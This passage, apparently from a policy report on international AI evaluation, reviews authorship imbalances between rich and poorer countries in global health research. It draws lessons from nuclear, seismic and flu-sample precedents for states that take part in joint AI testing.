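Researchers from rich countries often study disease in poorer ones together with local colleagues, who recruit patients, collect samples and know the population. Several studies have counted authors to find out who leads this work. In medical journals the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who directed it. These positions also affect a researcher's career and funding, according to *Authorship in studies conducted in low-and-middle income countries* (Pingray, Ortega and colleagues, 2020).

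The share of leading authors from poorer countries varies widely. *A review of authorship in herpes simplex virus type-2 (HSV-2) research* covers studies from 2000 to 2020, and *Ethical Principles and Practices in HIV Acquisition Research in Humanitarian Crises* covers a much smaller group. *Assessing patterns of authorship of low- and middle-income countries* covers cancer trials that companies ran in both rich and middle-income countries. In the table, "poorer" means low- or middle-income, and authors with posts in both rich and poorer countries count as being from poorer countries.

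| Type of research | First author from a poorer country | Last author from a poorer country | No author from a poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herpes (294 studies) | 49% | 41% | 18% |
| HIV in humanitarian crises (36 studies) | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| Commercial cancer trials (275 articles) | 7% | 7% | 40% |

The HIV studies show that local researchers can be included without being allowed to lead. More than nine in ten studies had an author from a poorer country, but researchers in rich countries directed more than three-quarters of them. In half of the cancer trial articles, researchers from middle-income countries appeared only in the middle of the author list. Some of those countries may have supplied few of the patients, so the 7 per cent figure is not an exact measure of unfairness. The cancer trials are still the most like AI testing, because a private company owns the product and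 usually designs the test.

The source of funding also seems to matter. *Global health collaborative research* describes a review of 7,100 articles on health research in Africa from 2013 to 2016. Local researchers were first authors of 53 per cent of the articles, and 13.5 per cent had no African author. The African share of authors was smallest in work with Americans, Canadians or Europeans and largest in work with researchers from other poorer countries. Another review, of almost 1,600 articles on clinical trials, found that researchers from poorer countries led least often when rich countries paid and most often when poorer countries did. This does not prove that funding decides who leads, because countries may prefer to pay for research that their own scientists already direct.

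To correct the imbalance, some funders require a local partner, and some journals ask authors to explain what local researchers contributed. There is little evidence that these requirements have changed who leads the research. *Authorship inequalities in global health research* examined 313 articles that a long-running HIV collaboration in southern Africa published between 2007 and 2020. Of the 157 articles with data from the region, 150 had authors from every participating country. The share of first and last authors from the poorest countries also rose over time, but one collaboration's record cannot show whether a reform or the researchers' growing experience caused this.

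Even in that collaboration, researchers from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were still much less likely to be first author than those from rich countries, with an odds ratio of 0.21. If a researcher from a rich country had a 20 per cent chance of being first author, a researcher from one of these poorer countries would have about a 5 per cent chance. South African and Swiss investigators led the collaboration, and South Africa is an upper-middle-income country. A strong regional partner can therefore lead a project while its poorer neighbours still do not.

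The imbalance also appears in research on decolonising global health. *Contemporary accounts and future directions for decolonising global health* found that, among papers on the subject written jointly by authors from rich and poorer countries, 69 per cent had a first author from a rich country and 22 per cent had one from a poorer country. This suggests that requiring a local author on a paper is easier than transferring leadership.

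A partner state in the Network's joint tests could record who chose the subject, designed the tasks and wrote the conclusions. Counting first authors would not work, because the test reports seem to list contributors by country. If the state's people translated tests one year and designed them the next, as some of Kenya's did in 2025, they are taking on more of the research. But its partners are using them mainly as labour if they are still only labelling answers after five years.

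### What carries over to AI

Indonesia and Norway both had something that stronger states could not easily get elsewhere. So did many health researchers in poorer countries, who had access to patients and knew the local population, but they seldom led the research. They had less power to refuse than Indonesia did. A government can withhold virus samples for years, but a doctor who turns down a foreign grant may lose a research career, and the funder can probably find another hospital. A partner state is therefore likely to get better terms for its specialists by negotiating centrally than by letting each university negotiate its own.

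The nuclear projects also show the value of practising on something harmless. Scientists from distrustful or unequal states worked together on cobalt and natural earthquakes years before any government would have shown them real weapons or tests. AI testers can practise together on open-weight models in the same way. In both projects, many people stayed for years and could build on what they had learned in earlier exercises. An AI institute that loses 40 per cent of its staff each year would struggle to build up that experience.

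The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. The British government controlled its warheads and could decide what to show the Norwegians. It owns no frontier model, so it cannot do the same for AI. The flu framework is a better precedent, because the WHO has signed contracts with private manufacturers. But those companies needed viruses from the network, and AI developers need much less from governments. For example, a company can collect Kiswahili text from its Kenyan users, within data protection law, without asking the Kenyan government. To bargain as Indonesia did, Kenya would need to offer something else, such as government contracts or incident records.

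Seismologists also had the advantage that seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Norway could record a Soviet explosion whether or not the Soviet government agreed. A developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally produces no such signal, so foreign institutes depend on the developer, its government or a whistleblower to tell them about it.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these earlier partnerships. The array that the Americans paid for in Norway around 1970 joined the treaty's monitoring network in 2000, because earthquakes and explosions still produced the same kinds of waves. Britain and Norway took three years to produce their first full report. At the British AI institute's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, AI's cyber capabilities would grow about 200-fold in that time. A test that took so long to design would be useless by the time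 it was ready. Secure rooms, rules for visitors, agreed definitions and people's skills stay useful for longer, so a long partnership can concentrate on these and replace its tests every few months. The Group of Scientific Experts similarly moved from telex messages to satellite links without changing its purpose.

Finally, software is far easier to copy than warheads, seismic stations or viruses, although laboratories can now build some viruses from a published genetic sequence. This helps partner states get free tools such as Inspect, but it weakens their bargaining position. Indonesia could keep withholding virus samples because companies needed new ones as the virus changed. But once Kenya has published a set of fraud tests, anyone can use them without offering anything in return, so it should agree on terms before publishing.

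Mistakes are also harder to undo with AI models than with warheads, because models can be copied. A thief who copies a model's file has the whole model, whereas a visitor who glimpses part of a warhead still cannot build one. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead and follow the pieces into storage, but nobody can prove that a developer who deletes a dangerous model kept no copy.
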